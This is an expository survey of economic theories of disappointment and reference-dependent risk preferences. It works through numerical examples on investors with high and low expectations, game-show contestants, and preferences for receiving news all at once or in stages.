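Masatlioglu and Raymond also extend Rabin's argument to the version with linear gains and losses. Suppose a person becomes less risk-averse as her wealth grows, and would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 on top of any other gamble over a wide range of wealth. She must then also refuse a bet with a 99.46% chance of winning almost $100,000 and a loss of $20,000 otherwise. This is a strong assumption about the small bet, because in this model a large existing risk should make that bet more acceptable. Diminishing sensitivity can avoid the conclusion, and Kőszegi and Rabin's example of the millionaire includes it.

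### Comparing outcomes state by state

Kőszegi and Rabin compare each outcome with every expected outcome, regardless of which events produce them. De Giorgi and Post (2008), in *Loss Aversion with a State-dependent Reference Point*, object that this can make the comparisons unrealistic. A fund manager whose clients judge her against a stock index will compare her return with the index's return in the same year, and will care little about what the index would have earned in a different year. If she holds exactly the shares in the index, she never falls behind it. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula still assigns her losses, because it also compares her return in a bad year with the index's return in a good one.

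De Giorgi and Post instead compare outcomes state by state, as Robert Sugden had proposed in 2003. A state is one way that events could turn out, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose a person expects a gamble that pays $100 on tails, and can switch to one that pays $101 on tails or one that pays $101 on heads. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the values are:

| Gamble | Compared with every expected outcome | Compared state by state |
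|---|---|---|
| $100 on tails, as expected | 25 | 50 |
| $101 on tails | 26 | 51 |
| $101 on heads | 26 | 1 |

Under Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, the two switches are equally good. In the state-by-state comparison, betting on heads is almost worthless, because whenever the coin lands tails she gets nothing instead of the $100 she would have had.

With this change, a person whose expectation always matches what she chooses compares each outcome with itself and never feels a gain or loss. De Giorgi and Post prove that she then chooses as if only consumption utility mattered. Because loss aversion is widespread, they conclude that the reference point usually includes something fixed from outside, such as a client's benchmark or an expectation that is slow to change.

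That conclusion follows only if people compare outcomes state by state. This comparison is natural for the fund manager, but it is closer to regret than to disappointment. Losing after a good chance of winning is the standard case of disappointment, yet someone who loses with a single lottery ticket has not fallen short of what she expected in that state, since she expected to lose in it. Kőszegi and Rabin make this criticism of Sugden's model. They also find it implausible that his model makes people strongly risk-seeking when they can swap an expected gamble for a sure amount. In the example, a person who expects $100 on tails would demand at least $60 to give up the gamble under state-by-state comparison, but only its average payoff of $50 under Kőszegi and Rabin's comparison.

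## The same modest success after high hopes and after low hopes

Two investors each end up with $100,000. One had expected $150,000 and the other $60,000, so the same wealth disappoints the first and elates the second. Each can now take a coin toss to win or lose $20,000. Both have the same utility for money, so any difference in their choices must come from what they had expected.

This comparison motivates *High Hopes and Disappointment* (2019), a preprint by the economist Philip Dybvig and the mathematician Chris Rogers that Dybvig's *Curriculum vitae* (2026) still lists among his active working papers. This summary of their idea relies on Delong (2010), *BSDEs with time-delayed generators of a moving average type*, a mathematical paper on valuing payoffs over time. In Delong's account, an investor who expected to be rich but had only a modest success should have different risk preferences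 from one who expected little and had the same success. Dybvig and Rogers therefore use the investor's past beliefs about the payoff as the reference point. Delong doesn't report which of the two investors they expect to take more risk.

Delong contrasts this approach with models of habit, in which people compare what they consume now with what they consumed before. Past consumption and expected consumption can differ widely. An heir who has lived on a student's income while waiting for a fortune is used to consuming little but expects to consume much more. If the fortune turns out to be small, she will be disappointed even though she can consume more than before.

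### Why most of the theories treat the investors alike

Theories that derive the expectation from the gamble on offer don't use the $150,000 or the $60,000. If u is linear, both investors value the toss at $96,000 in Bell's model with k at 0.4, $93,333 in Gul's with β at 1, and $100,000 in Loomes and Sugden's. The two investors also value the toss as much as each other in the choice-acclimating version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory.

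The first investor's past hopes affect her choice only if the coin toss can still change how she feels about them. Suppose a dollar of disappointment weighs 0.6, as in the bonus example. Having $100,000 after expecting $150,000 then lowers her satisfaction by $30,000. If that disappointment is settled, the reduction is the same whether or not she tosses the coin, so it can't affect her choice. If she would instead feel $30,000 short of her hopes after winning and $70,000 short after losing, compared with $50,000 now, then her old expectation is still her reference point.

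The investors might also differ for a reason unrelated to disappointment. The one who expected $150,000 may have done so because she made bold investments, and she may have made them because she likes risk. Isolating the effect of expectations requires cases in which luck determines who falls short.

### The coin toss with an inherited expectation

Let H be the inherited expectation, w the investor's final wealth, and g a function that turns the gap between them into a feeling. Total utility is then:

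w + g(w − H)

The utility of wealth itself is linear, so any dislike of a fair coin toss must come from g. Suppose first that g rises by 1 for each dollar of surplus and falls by 2 for each dollar of shortfall.

1. The disappointed investor (H = $150,000) gets 100,000 − 2 × 50,000 = 0 if she keeps what she has. The toss gives her 120,000 − 2 × 30,000 = 60,000 or 80,000 − 2 × 70,000 = −60,000, which also averages 0.
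2. The elated investor (H = $60,000) gets 100,000 + 40,000 = 140,000 if she keeps what she has. The toss gives her 180,000 or 100,000, which also averages 140,000.
3. A third investor, who expected exactly $100,000, gets 100,000 if she keeps it. The toss gives her 120,000 + 20,000 = 140,000 or 80,000 − 2 × 20,000 = 40,000, which averages only 90,000.

The first two investors don't mind the toss, while the third would give up $3,333 to avoid it. All three weigh disappointment twice as heavily as elation, but this matters only when a gamble could leave them either above or below what they expected. The disappointed investor falls short whichever way the coin lands, and the elated one comes out ahead either way. So with straight lines, high hopes and low hopes have the same effect on a small gamble, making people less cautious than they would be if they had got what they expected.

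For the two investors to choose differently, g has to curve. One possibility is diminishing sensitivity, where each further dollar above or below the expectation matters less. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a gap of x counts as about x to the power 0.88. If gaps are measured in thousands of dollars and shortfalls still count double, the disappointed investor's $50,000 shortfall produces a disappointment of 2 × 50^0.88 = 62.5. After the toss, it would be 39.9 if she won and 84.1 if she lost, an average of 62.0. The toss makes her feel slightly better on average because, so far below her hopes, losing another $20,000 adds less disappointment than winning $20,000 removes. The elated investor's pleasure drops from 25.7 to an average of 25.3, so she prefers to keep what she has.

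Loomes and Sugden's curve makes large gaps count more than proportionally, which reverses both preferences. Let g(z) = 0.01 × z × |z|, again in thousands of dollars. The disappointed investor's shortfall subtracts 25 if she does nothing. If she tosses the coin, it subtracts 9 or 49, an average of 29, so she refuses. The elated investor's surplus adds 16 if she does nothing and 4 or 36 if she tosses the coin, an average of 20, so she accepts. This example uses only the shape of D, and it doesn't need their limit on the slope because the expectation is fixed.

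### A toss large enough to reach the expectation

Now raise the stake to $60,000. Winning would take the disappointed investor to $160,000, just above her old hopes, and losing would take the elated investor to $40,000, well below hers. The table gives the sure wealth that each investor would find as good as the toss:

| Stake and prior expectation | Straight lines | Diminishing sensitivity | Loomes and Sugden's curve |
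|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000, expected $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,260 | $98,020 |
| $20,000, expected $100,000 | $96,670 | $97,500 | $100,000 |
| $20,000, expected $60,000 | $100,000 | $99,770 | $102,200 |
| $60,000, expected $150,000 | $98,330 | $101,780 | $83,810 |
| $60,000, expected $100,000 | $90,000 | $92,890 | $100,000 |
| $60,000, expected $60,000 | $95,000 | $93,080 | $116,300 |

With straight lines, both investors now dislike the toss. The last $10,000 of the disappointed investor's winnings would take her above her expectation and count only as a surplus, while every dollar she lost would deepen her shortfall. The elated investor is more cautious, because a loss would leave her $20,000 below her expectation.

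With diminishing sensitivity, the disappointed investor likes the large toss much more than the small one. She would like a $50,000 toss even better, and would want $2,370 to give it up. Winning it would cancel her disappointment, while losing it would double her shortfall, but she is fairly insensitive to further losses. The fair coin tosses that tempt her most are those she could win to get almost exactly what she had expected. The elated investor is now about as cautious as someone who had expected $100,000.

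These results assume that each dollar of wealth is worth the same. If the investors instead valued wealth by its square root and were unaffected by their expectations, each would pay about $1,010 to avoid the $20,000 toss. That is roughly four times the $260 by which diminishing sensitivity makes the disappointed investor favour the toss, so she may turn it down and still be less reluctant than the elated investor. To tell which curve is right, an observer therefore has to compare people with the same wealth but different expectations, not just see whether a disappointed person gambles.

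### How far the old expectation has adapted

The disappointed investor's expectation may soon drift down from $150,000 towards $100,000 as she gets used to having that amount. With diminishing sensitivity, this at first makes her keener on the $20,000 toss. When her expectation has dropped to $120,000, a win would bring her exactly up to it, and she values the toss at $101,000. When it has dropped to $110,000, a win would take her past it, and she values the toss at $99,580. Once she expects what she has, she values it at $97,500.

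The same theory can therefore predict a taste for risk soon after a disappointment and caution later. To test it, researchers must either observe the expectation or estimate it under restrictions that could fail.

### Losing traders and imagined futures

Greenberg (2013), in *When imagining future wealth influences risky decision making*, cites a 2005 study in which Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found that morning losses often lead investors to trade riskily in the afternoon. This favours diminishing sensitivity over Loomes and Sugden's curve, which would make a disappointed trader more careful. But a trader who is losing money at noon has less money than she started the day with, as well as less than she had hoped to have. Ordinary loss aversion around the status quo therefore fits the result just as well, provided that each further loss hurts less than the last.

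Greenberg tried to change people's beliefs about their future wealth. 190 students at Vassar College took part in two online sessions a little over a week apart. In one session, 130 of them read a description of a future in which they had become wealthy, and in the other, one in which they had become poor. Half read about the wealthy future first. The remaining 60 students read nothing. Everyone then made ten choices between a safer bet, which paid $8.00 at best, and a riskier one, which paid $15.40 or $0.40. The chance of the higher payment rose from one choice to the next. A person who cares only about the average payoff would take the safer bet four times.

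Students who imagined being wealthy took the safer bet 3.89 times on average. Those who imagined nothing took it 5.32 times in the first session and 5.45 times in the second, and those who imagined being poor took it 5.62 times. Only the effect of imagined wealth was statistically significant. Of the 130 students who imagined both, 83 were more cautious when they imagined poverty, 16 were more cautious when they imagined wealth, and 31 made the same number of safe choices each time.

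The direction matches what diminishing sensitivity predicts for high hopes and goes against Loomes and Sugden's curve. The details fit less well. A prize of a few dollars is tiny next to a fortune or a life of poverty, and even a curved g is almost straight over such a short stretch. If the imagined futures served as reference points, both should therefore have brought the students close to four safe choices, but only imagined wealth did.

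Greenberg derived the hypotheses from expected utility, which offers a simpler explanation, that people who think they will be rich feel they can afford to gamble. Some students may also have been acting a part, since the instructions told them to put themselves in the position of the person described. In 17 cases, students who imagined being wealthy took the riskier bet in all ten choices, including the one where it had the smallest chance of paying $15.40. This happened three times after imagined poverty and once in the group that read nothing. Nobody in the experiment missed an expectation either, because the students who imagined becoming rich didn't then learn that it wouldn't happen.

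### Game-show contestants

A television game show comes closer to the case of the two investors, because it raises and dashes people's hopes by chance. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, examined 151 contestants in the Dutch, German and American versions of the show, broadcast between 2002 and 2007. A contestant usually picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which in the Dutch version hold from €0.01 to €5 million, with an average of about €400,000. She then opens the others in stages, and each one shows a prize she can no longer win. After each stage, a "banker" offers her a sure sum for her own briefcase. If she refuses every offer, she gets whatever is in her briefcase.

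The offers start at less than a tenth of the average remaining prize and approach the full average in the later rounds. They depend on which prizes remain and give no hint about what is in her briefcase. Each decision is therefore a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds, and luck determines whether she has lost large or small prizes before reaching it.

Post and colleagues classed a contestant as a loser if her average remaining prize would still be among the lowest third for that round even after she had eliminated her smallest prize. They classed her as a winner if her average would still be among the highest third after she had eliminated her largest. The table shows how often each group accepted the banker's offer from the second round on, together with the results of a classroom version in which students played for a ten-thousandth of the Dutch amounts:

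| Version | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Classroom, small stakes | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Losers accepted least often everywhere, although the banker offered them better terms. In the eighth round of the German show, offers to the eleven losers averaged 117% of the mean remaining prize, and none accepted. Offers to the eleven neutral contestants averaged 89%, and six accepted.

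Winners also accepted less often than neutral contestants, but by a smaller margin, and the difference almost disappeared in the classroom. Playing on was also less risky for winners because, by definition, their average remaining prize would still be high even if the next briefcase contained their largest one. The raw percentages may therefore overstate how much good luck changed their taste for risk.

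Post and colleagues therefore fitted an expected-utility model to each group separately. They used the estimates to value a coin toss for €10,000 or nothing, which pays €5,000 on average. The Dutch estimates put the value of the toss at about €6,780 for losers, €1,960 for neutral contestants and €3,150 for winners. Losers were risk-seeking in the estimates for all three countries. The evidence on winners is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because in the American estimates winners are more cautious than neutral contestants about a toss for €10,000 or €100,000, and less cautious only about a toss for €1 million.

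### Frank and Susanne

Post and colleagues describe Frank, a Dutch contestant who still had a €500,000 prize in play after six rounds, when his average remaining prize was €102,006. In the next round he eliminated the €500,000, and the average fell to €2,508. By the ninth round, only two prizes were left, €10 and €10,000. The banker offered him €6,000, well above the average of €5,005, but he refused and won €10.

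Susanne, a German contestant, had the opposite experience. Her average remaining prize rose from €21,431 in the second round to €125,000 in the ninth, when only €100,000 and €150,000 were left. She refused a sure €125,000 and won €150,000. Post and colleagues call this choice clearly risk-seeking, but someone who neither liked nor disliked risk could have made it too.

Loomes and Sugden's curve fits Susanne's choice but not Frank's, while diminishing sensitivity fits Frank's but predicts that Susanne would have taken the money. With straight lines, Susanne would have been indifferent if both prizes exceeded her expectation, but Frank should have accepted, since refusing lowered his average winnings by €995.

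Even for Frank, the explanation requires a strongly curved g and an expectation that had already come most of the way down. If he still compared everything with €102,006, the last gamble would have been worth about €5,020 to him with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, because €10 and €10,000 are both so far below that level that the curve between them is nearly straight. He should then have taken the €6,000. If his expectation had fallen to €10,000, the largest prize he could still win, the gamble would have been worth about €5,460, which is still less than the offer. With the same expectation and the sharper curve that Post and colleagues estimated from the Dutch shows, an exponent of 0.516, it would have been worth about €7,390.

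### A reference point that adapts slowly

Post and colleagues show how one value function could make losers bold and winners fairly bold. They take an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000, the exponent of 0.88, and a loss that counts 2.25 times as much as a gain. The certainty equivalent then depends on the reference point:

- €44,169 for a neutral contestant whose reference point is the average of €50,000.
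- €52,255 for a loser who still compares everything with the larger prize, €75,000.
- €47,745 for a winner who still compares everything with the smaller prize, €25,000.

The loser seeks risk because both outcomes are shortfalls. The winner is still risk-averse, but less so than the neutral contestant, because neither outcome would feel like a loss. This is the same order as in the table for the two investors with a $20,000 toss and diminishing sensitivity. The winners' boldness relative to the neutral group is little evidence of diminishing sensitivity, since straight lines that meet at the expectation would also produce it. The evidence for diminishing sensitivity comes from the losers, who even refused offers above the average.

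To fit contestants' decisions, Post and colleagues model the reference point as a multiple of the current offer. The multiple depends on how the average remaining prize has changed over the last two rounds and since the start. In the Dutch estimates, leaving aside a smaller adjustment for the change since the start, the reference point is about 47% of the offer if the average hasn't changed over two rounds, about 76% if it has halved, and about 33% if it has doubled. The reference point therefore follows the contestant's luck with a lag.

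This model correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, against 76% for expected utility. The difference was smaller in Germany (89% against 85%) and in the United States (91% against 89%). The estimated exponents (0.516, 0.486 and 0.836) were all below 1, which means diminishing sensitivity, whereas Loomes and Sugden's curve would need an exponent above 1. But Post and colleagues assumed the same exponent above and below the reference point, so their estimates can't show whether disappointment and elation curve differently. Also, no one asked the contestants what they expected to win, and the researchers inferred the reference point from the same choices it is supposed to explain.

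### What else could explain the contestants' choices

The most obvious rival explanation is that losers play for less money, and people may worry less about risk when less is at stake. Post and colleagues reply that losers usually still had thousands or tens of thousands of euros to play for, amounts at which people in other studies are risk-averse. If only the stakes mattered, winners should have been the most cautious group, but they accepted fewer offers than neutral contestants. However, a study of the Italian show by Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, which Post and colleagues summarise, found that contestants were practically risk-neutral about small amounts and risk-averse about large ones, which fits the rival explanation.

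Prospect theory has also done less well elsewhere. Steffen Andersen and colleagues estimated it with data from the British show, using several plausible reference points, and found no loss aversion. Post and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between studies to different assumptions about how far ahead contestants look and how often they make mistakes. They also do not reject expected utility outright, because a utility function that had risk-seeking stretches and shifted with past outcomes could fit the data better. The effects of such a function would be hard to distinguish from those of a reference point.

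Contestants may also take risks because they are on television. Frank was playing in front of a large audience, and after losing his chance of €500,000 he may have preferred a last dramatic gamble to going home with €6,000. Contestants who refused high offers often said that they were playing for the largest remaining prize. They may have made that prize their goal during the game without ever having expected to win it.

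### The same amount in a cheap game and an expensive one

Within one version of the show, losers always have less money at stake than winners, whereas Dybvig and Rogers's investors have the same wealth. Post and colleagues ran classroom experiments that come closer to comparing people with the same amount at stake. In one, 40 students played with the Dutch prizes divided by 10,000, which averaged about €40. In the other, 40 students from the same university played with the prizes divided by 1,000, which averaged about €400. Both groups played with a host and a live audience, and faced the same sequences of good and bad luck, taken from 40 Dutch episodes. The students could keep what they won.

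Winning €100 is a success in the low-stakes game but a let-down in the high-stakes one. Students nevertheless behaved almost identically in the two games. On average, they stopped at round 6.9 in both, and the best offers they refused averaged 82.4% of the average remaining prize in the low-stakes game and 82.5% in the high-stakes one. If people cared only about the amount of money, students in the high-stakes game should have been much more cautious, because choices in the low-stakes game alone suggested that caution rises steeply with the stakes.

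Post and colleagues fitted a utility function to the students' choices in each game. For a coin toss between €100 and nothing, the certainty equivalent is about €29 under the function from the low-stakes game and about €48 under the one from the high-stakes game. For a toss between €1,000 and nothing, the figures are about €36 and €294. By these estimates, students were nearly risk-neutral about a toss for €100 when they had reason to hope for hundreds of euros, but very cautious about it when they had reason to hope for about €40.

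This comparison is the closest these data come to the two investors, and the students with higher hopes took more risk. Diminishing sensitivity predicts that difference for people who are clearly below or clearly above their expectations, while Loomes and Sugden's curve predicts the opposite. On average, neither group sought risk at these amounts, as one would expect if ordinary caution about money were added to a mild effect of disappointment.

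The comparison is still indirect. The two functions summarise all the students' choices, by losers, winners and neutral players, and few of those choices involved exactly €100. The students may also have judged every amount as a fraction of the prizes on the screen, just as €100 off seems a lot for a coat and little for a car. In that case, the range of prizes would change their choices even if they had never formed an expectation. Guido Baltussen, Post and van den Assem later compared versions of the show from the same country with very different prizes. Contestants again responded similarly to the stakes relative to their initial level. That confirms the classroom result with far more money at stake, but either expectations or comparison with the other prizes could still explain it.

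## When expectations are revised before the outcome

A game-show contestant opens briefcases one at a time, and each one changes what she can expect to win. Most of the models so far include only two moments, when a person forms an expectation and when she learns the outcome. If news arrives in between, a theory must also specify which of her successive expectations still matter and whether she feels disappointed as soon as her prospects worsen.

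### Delong's valuation rule

Delong lets every past expectation count. At any time before the payment, a payoff is worth what the person now expects from it, minus a penalty if she used to expect more or plus a reward if she used to expect less. If V(s) is the payment she expected at time s, then:

Value at t = a·V(t) − ∫₀ᵗ [V(s) − V(t)]·m(s) ds

The integral adds up the gaps between her earlier expectations and her present one, each multiplied by a positive weight m(s). The discount factor a stays below 1 until the payment.

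Delong derives the rule from a backward stochastic differential equation. Such an equation describes a randomly changing quantity whose final value is known, and one solves it backward to find the earlier values. Here the final value is the payment itself. On average, the value grows at a rate proportional to the average of all its past values. After a period of high expectations it therefore grows faster, and since it must still end at the payment, it has to be lower now.

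A simplified version with three dates leaves out the discount and gives each earlier expectation a weight of 0.2. A ticket pays $1,700 if two coins both land heads and $100 otherwise, with payment soon after the second toss. At date 0, the holder expects $500. If the first coin lands heads, her expectation rises to $900 at date 1. If the second then lands tails, it falls to $100 at date 2. Her earlier expectations exceed this by $400 and $800, so the value is $100 − 0.2 × ($400 + $800) = −$140.

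| Payoff and coin tosses | Expected at date 0 | Expected at date 1 | Expected at date 2 | Value at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Ticket, first coin tails | $500 | $100 | $100 | $20 |
| Ticket, heads then tails | $500 | $900 | $100 | −$140 |
| Ticket, two heads | $500 | $900 | $1,700 | $2,100 |

The ticket never pays less than the sure $100, but it has a lower value at date 2 unless both coins land heads. Delong proves that the full rule has the same property. A payoff certain to be positive can have a negative value at any time before payment, which Delong interprets as extreme disappointment.

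The holder would still keep her ticket. If she lost it at date 2, she would expect nothing after having expected $500 and $900, and the value would be −$280. At date 0, she would also choose the ticket over the sure $100, because she has no past expectations yet and the rule ranks payoffs by their averages. The ticket does worse only when having had high hopes is compared with never having had them, and she can't choose between those at date 2.

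### Rozen on short-lived improvements

Delong connects this result with the economist Kareen Rozen's 2010 theory of habit, in which a person's total utility need not rise when her consumption does. By Delong's account, Rozen observed that a period of luxury may not improve someone's welfare overall if she then returns to a humble life. Suppose a person's utility each month is √(c − h), where c is her consumption in hundreds of dollars and h is half of what she consumed the month before. If she always consumes 10, her total utility over two months is 4.47. If she instead consumes 20 in the first month and 10 in the second, the total is only 3.87, because h rises to 10 and the second month adds no utility. If she consumes 20 in both months, the total is 7.04.

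A short-lived improvement can do harm whether the standard of comparison is past consumption, as in Rozen, or past expectations, as in Delong. Under Delong's rule, better prospects are sure to raise the value only if the present expectation exceeds all earlier ones. Delong compares this condition to Rozen's axiom of gains monotonicity.

Delong also proposes a rule that penalises past volatility instead of past expectations. Every swing in the expected payment, up or down, adds a penalty, so the payment's value rises only when the expected payment grows by more than the penalty.

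The first rule cannot produce the risk aversion in Bell's model, although Delong presents the rule as a dynamic version of that model. A dollar of shortfall has the same weight as a dollar of surplus, so a sure $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing start out with the same value. The weights on past expectations also shrink to zero as the payment approaches, so an employee who hoped for $10,000 values her $5,000 bonus at $5,000 once she has it. The rule also does not produce the difference in risk preferences that Delong takes from Dybvig and Rogers as motivation. While the two investors wait for their $100,000, the one with the higher past hopes values it less, but both are indifferent to a new, fair coin toss.

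### Risk attitudes that depend on past results

In *History-dependent risk attitude*, Dillenberger and Rozen (2015) model a person who faces a series of gambles and whose attitude to risk depends on whether her earlier results were disappointing or elating. She classes each result by comparing it with a threshold. They show that the model is equivalent to two biases. One is the reinforcement effect, which makes her more risk-averse after a disappointment than after an elation. The other is the primacy effect, which gives early results the greatest influence on her attitude.

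Both biases follow from a requirement that her classifications be consistent. The result of one gamble may be a chance to play another. How much she values that chance depends on how risk-averse she is, which in turn depends on whether she classed the result as disappointing or elating. A result she classes as disappointing must therefore be worth less than her threshold when she values it with the level of risk aversion that disappointment gives her, and one she classes as elating must be worth more than the threshold at the level that elation gives her.

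An example shows how this produces reinforcement. The threshold is the certainty equivalent, as in Gul's theory, and β, the extra weight on disappointment, depends on the person's history. Her utility is linear. A coin toss gives her either a sure $4,000 or a gamble with an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. The certainty equivalent of the coin toss is between $4,000 and the value of the gamble, so getting the gamble is elating if it is worth more than $4,000 to her. The gamble is worth $5,000 if β is 0 and $3,333 if β is 1.

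- **Without reinforcement:** β is 1 after an elation and 0 after a disappointment. If she classes the gamble as elating, it is worth $3,333, which is too little. If she classes it as disappointing, it is worth $5,000, which is too much. She has no consistent way to class it.
- **With reinforcement:** β is 0 after an elation and 1 after a disappointment. Now both classifications are consistent. An optimist can treat the gamble as good news and value it at $5,000, and a pessimist can treat it as bad news and value it at $3,333.

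The primacy effect appears only when there is a third stage. If β depends only on the latest result, and is 0.5 after an elation and 1 after a disappointment, the even chance of $10,000 is worth $4,000 or $3,333 respectively. The first toss now gives her either a sure $3,600 or a second stage. The second stage has a 90% chance of leading to that gamble, a 2% chance of paying $29,000 and an 8% chance of paying nothing.

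1. If she classes reaching the second stage as elating, the chance of nothing gets little extra weight. Her certainty equivalent for the stage is then slightly above the value of the gamble, so getting the gamble disappoints her and she values it at $3,333. The whole stage is worth $3,409.
2. If she classes reaching it as disappointing, the chance of nothing weighs more. Her certainty equivalent is then slightly below the value of the gamble, so getting the gamble elates her and she values it at $4,000. The whole stage is worth $3,870.

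The stage is worth too little to elate her and too much to disappoint her when compared with $3,600. Such cases can be ruled out only if she is at least as risk-averse after a disappointment followed by an elation as she is after an elation followed by a disappointment, so the earlier result must count for more.

### Evidence on reinforcement

The game-show losers took more risk after bad luck, which is the opposite of what reinforcement predicts. Other evidence is mixed. Angerer, Dutcher and colleagues (2021) had 759 people play a lottery decided by pure chance. In another lottery nearly a year later, the earlier winners took significantly more risk than the losers. The winners had done better than they could have expected, so this result fits reinforcement, and the delay makes a passing good mood an unlikely explanation.

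*The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* reports two experiments with the reverse result. People chose between hypothetical 50–50 gambles, and the experimenters mixed in extra pairs in which people could only win, pairs in which they could only lose, or both. Good experiences made people take less risk in the ordinary choices and bad experiences made them take more, even after the extra pairs had stopped. However, a run of gambles that people can only win may also raise their expectations, so the good experiences were not necessarily elating.

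Saponaro's *Risk Taking Under Assimilation and Contrast* attributes the influence of history to memory and attention rather than disappointment. On this account, people pay little attention to a risky option that resembles the past and too much to one that differs sharply from it. They therefore overlook gradual changes and overreact to sudden ones, so a slow decline in someone's prospects could affect her choices less than a sudden drop of the same size.

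Preferences that depend on the whole history of disappointment and elation are also hard to calculate, because after ten stages there are 1,024 possible histories. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to reduce the information that must be kept about the past. Two histories can be treated as the same if they leave a person in the same circumstances and with the same valuation of every future plan, and if this remains true whatever happens next. Haskell proves that no smaller record of the past allows the person's preferences to be calculated stage by stage. Under further conditions, this record divides into a part that affects the person's beliefs and a part that affects her tastes. The lottery winners might differ from the losers in their beliefs, by thinking themselves lucky, or in their tastes, by minding a loss less.

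### Why one might want the news all at once

Suppose a person wins $4,000 if two coins both land heads. Her utility is linear and her β is 1. If she learns only the final result, she has a 25% chance of $4,000, which Gul's formula values at 1,000 ÷ 1.75 = $571. If she watches the coins one at a time and revises her expectation after the first, one has to work backward:

1. After a first heads, she has an even chance of $4,000, which is worth 2,000 ÷ 1.5 = $1,333.
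2. Before the first toss, she has an even chance of reaching that position. This is worth 667 ÷ 1.5 = $444.

She would therefore pay $127 not to watch. The odds and the prize are the same, but watching gives her two occasions for disappointment.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta first worked out an example of this kind, with Gul's preferences, in 1999. Dillenberger proved in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (2010) that a person always prefers to have uncertainty resolved all at once if and only if her preferences satisfy negative certainty independence. This axiom permits the common-ratio effect but rules out its reverse. The proof assumes that she prefers more money to less and doesn't care when the news comes as long as it comes all at once. It also assumes that replacing a gamble in the second stage of a two-stage gamble with one she prefers makes her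 like the whole gamble better.

The coin example shows why the two patterns go together. After a first heads, the remaining gamble is worth a sure $1,333 to her. Before the first toss, an even chance of a sure $1,333 is worth $444, while an even chance of the gamble is worth $571. The sure amount loses the appeal of certainty when she may not get it, which is the common-ratio effect. Someone who watches the coins works backward, replacing the gamble with the sure $1,333, and so values the whole prospect at only $444.

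In Gul's theory, a person with a positive β prefers to learn the result all at once, and a person with a negative β prefers to learn it in stages, whatever the shape of u. Risk aversion alone does not guarantee a preference for learning the result all at once. Dillenberger gives an example of a risk-averse person who sometimes prefers to learn it gradually.

Not all models of disappointment imply the preference, either. Dillenberger proves that rank-dependent utility and quadratic utility do not imply it, except where they coincide with expected utility. The choice-acclimating version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory belongs to both classes when it satisfies dominance. Suppose η is 1 and λ is 2, and a coin toss gives a person either $100 or a 70.7% chance of $200, which she also values at $100. If she works backward as before, both results of the toss are equally good, so the toss cannot disappoint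 her and the arrangement is worth $100 to her. If she learns everything at once, she compares $0, $100 and $200 with one another, and the arrangement is worth only about $85 to her.

Frequent news can remove almost all of a gamble's value for someone with a positive β. Suppose a person with a β of 1 wins $1,000 if most of an odd number of fair coins land heads, so her chance of winning is always one half. The gamble is worth $333 to her with one coin, $259 with three coins that she watches one at a time, and less than a dollar with 101 coins watched the same way. She gives heads a weight of one third at each toss, so she values the gamble as if each coin had a one-in-three chance of landing heads. With that chance, a long series of tosses almost never produces a majority of heads.

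Dillenberger suggests that this effect may help explain expensive insurance on small items. One retailer charged $1.70 a week, or nearly $90 a year, to insure a $90 phone, when a fair price was probably closer to $9 a year. This explanation requires owners to reconsider the risk repeatedly during the year, which most may not do.

The case for complete information is stronger when news can guide a decision, because a person who learns everything before she acts can choose the best action and also avoid the fluctuations. Partial news may be worse than none if it upsets her without helping her decide. Dillenberger's example is a student who wants her final grade as soon as possible but would rather wait than get the marks for each question separately.

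Direct evidence was scarce when Dillenberger wrote. In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, about 60% of participants priced two-stage gambles in a way that fitted Dillenberger's three assumptions. Halevy classed about 40% of participants as departing from expected utility while still working backward. On average, this group priced the two gambles that resolved in a single stage about equally, and put a lower price on the one that resolved gradually.

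### Gains and losses in beliefs

In Dillenberger's model, a person doesn't care whether the news comes today or next month. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, made the timing matter by treating news as the source of gains and losses. In each period, a person's utility is the ordinary utility of what she consumes plus a gain-loss term for every change in her beliefs about present and future consumption. As in their earlier work, bad news weighs λ times as much as equally good news. News about future consumption has a weight γ between 0 and 1, while news about current consumption has a weight of 1.

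Kőszegi and Rabin measure how far beliefs have moved by matching the old and new distributions from the worst outcome to the best. In their example, someone expects an even chance of spending 0 or 100 minutes with the actor Johnny Depp. If she learns that it is now an even chance of 20 or 120 minutes, she feels a gain of 20 minutes. If it is now 20 or 80, she has mixed feelings, because the worse outcome has improved and the better one has got worse. Their earlier method compared every new outcome with every old one, so it would have given her gains and losses even if her beliefs hadn't changed.

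Suppose she has an even chance of $100 or nothing next month, and could hear a forecast today that is right with probability q. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the feelings on average cost her:

Cost = 100 × [½γ(q − ½) + q(1 − q)]

The first part is the cost of the forecast, and the second is the cost of learning the outcome later. Without a forecast, the cost is $25.

| Forecast | Cost if γ = 1 | Cost if γ = 0.4 |
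|---|---|---|
| None | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Right 55% of the time | $27.25 | $25.75 |
| Right 75% of the time | $31.25 | $23.75 |
| Always right | $25.00 | $10.00 |

If γ is 1, a perfect forecast only moves the same feelings to an earlier date, and an imperfect one adds a chance of false hope. If γ is 0.4, early bad news hurts less, so she wants a good forecast but still avoids a poor one. In general, she wants the forecast only if γ is below 2q − 1. For any γ above zero, some forecasts are too weak to be worth hearing, because a slight change in her beliefs already hurts on average but hardly reduces the surprise still to come.

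Kőszegi and Rabin extend these results to longer series of signals, but only for two possible outcomes, while Dillenberger's theorem allows any finite number of outcomes. Combining two pieces of news always helps if this delays neither. Receiving all the news earlier also helps if γ increases as the outcome approaches.

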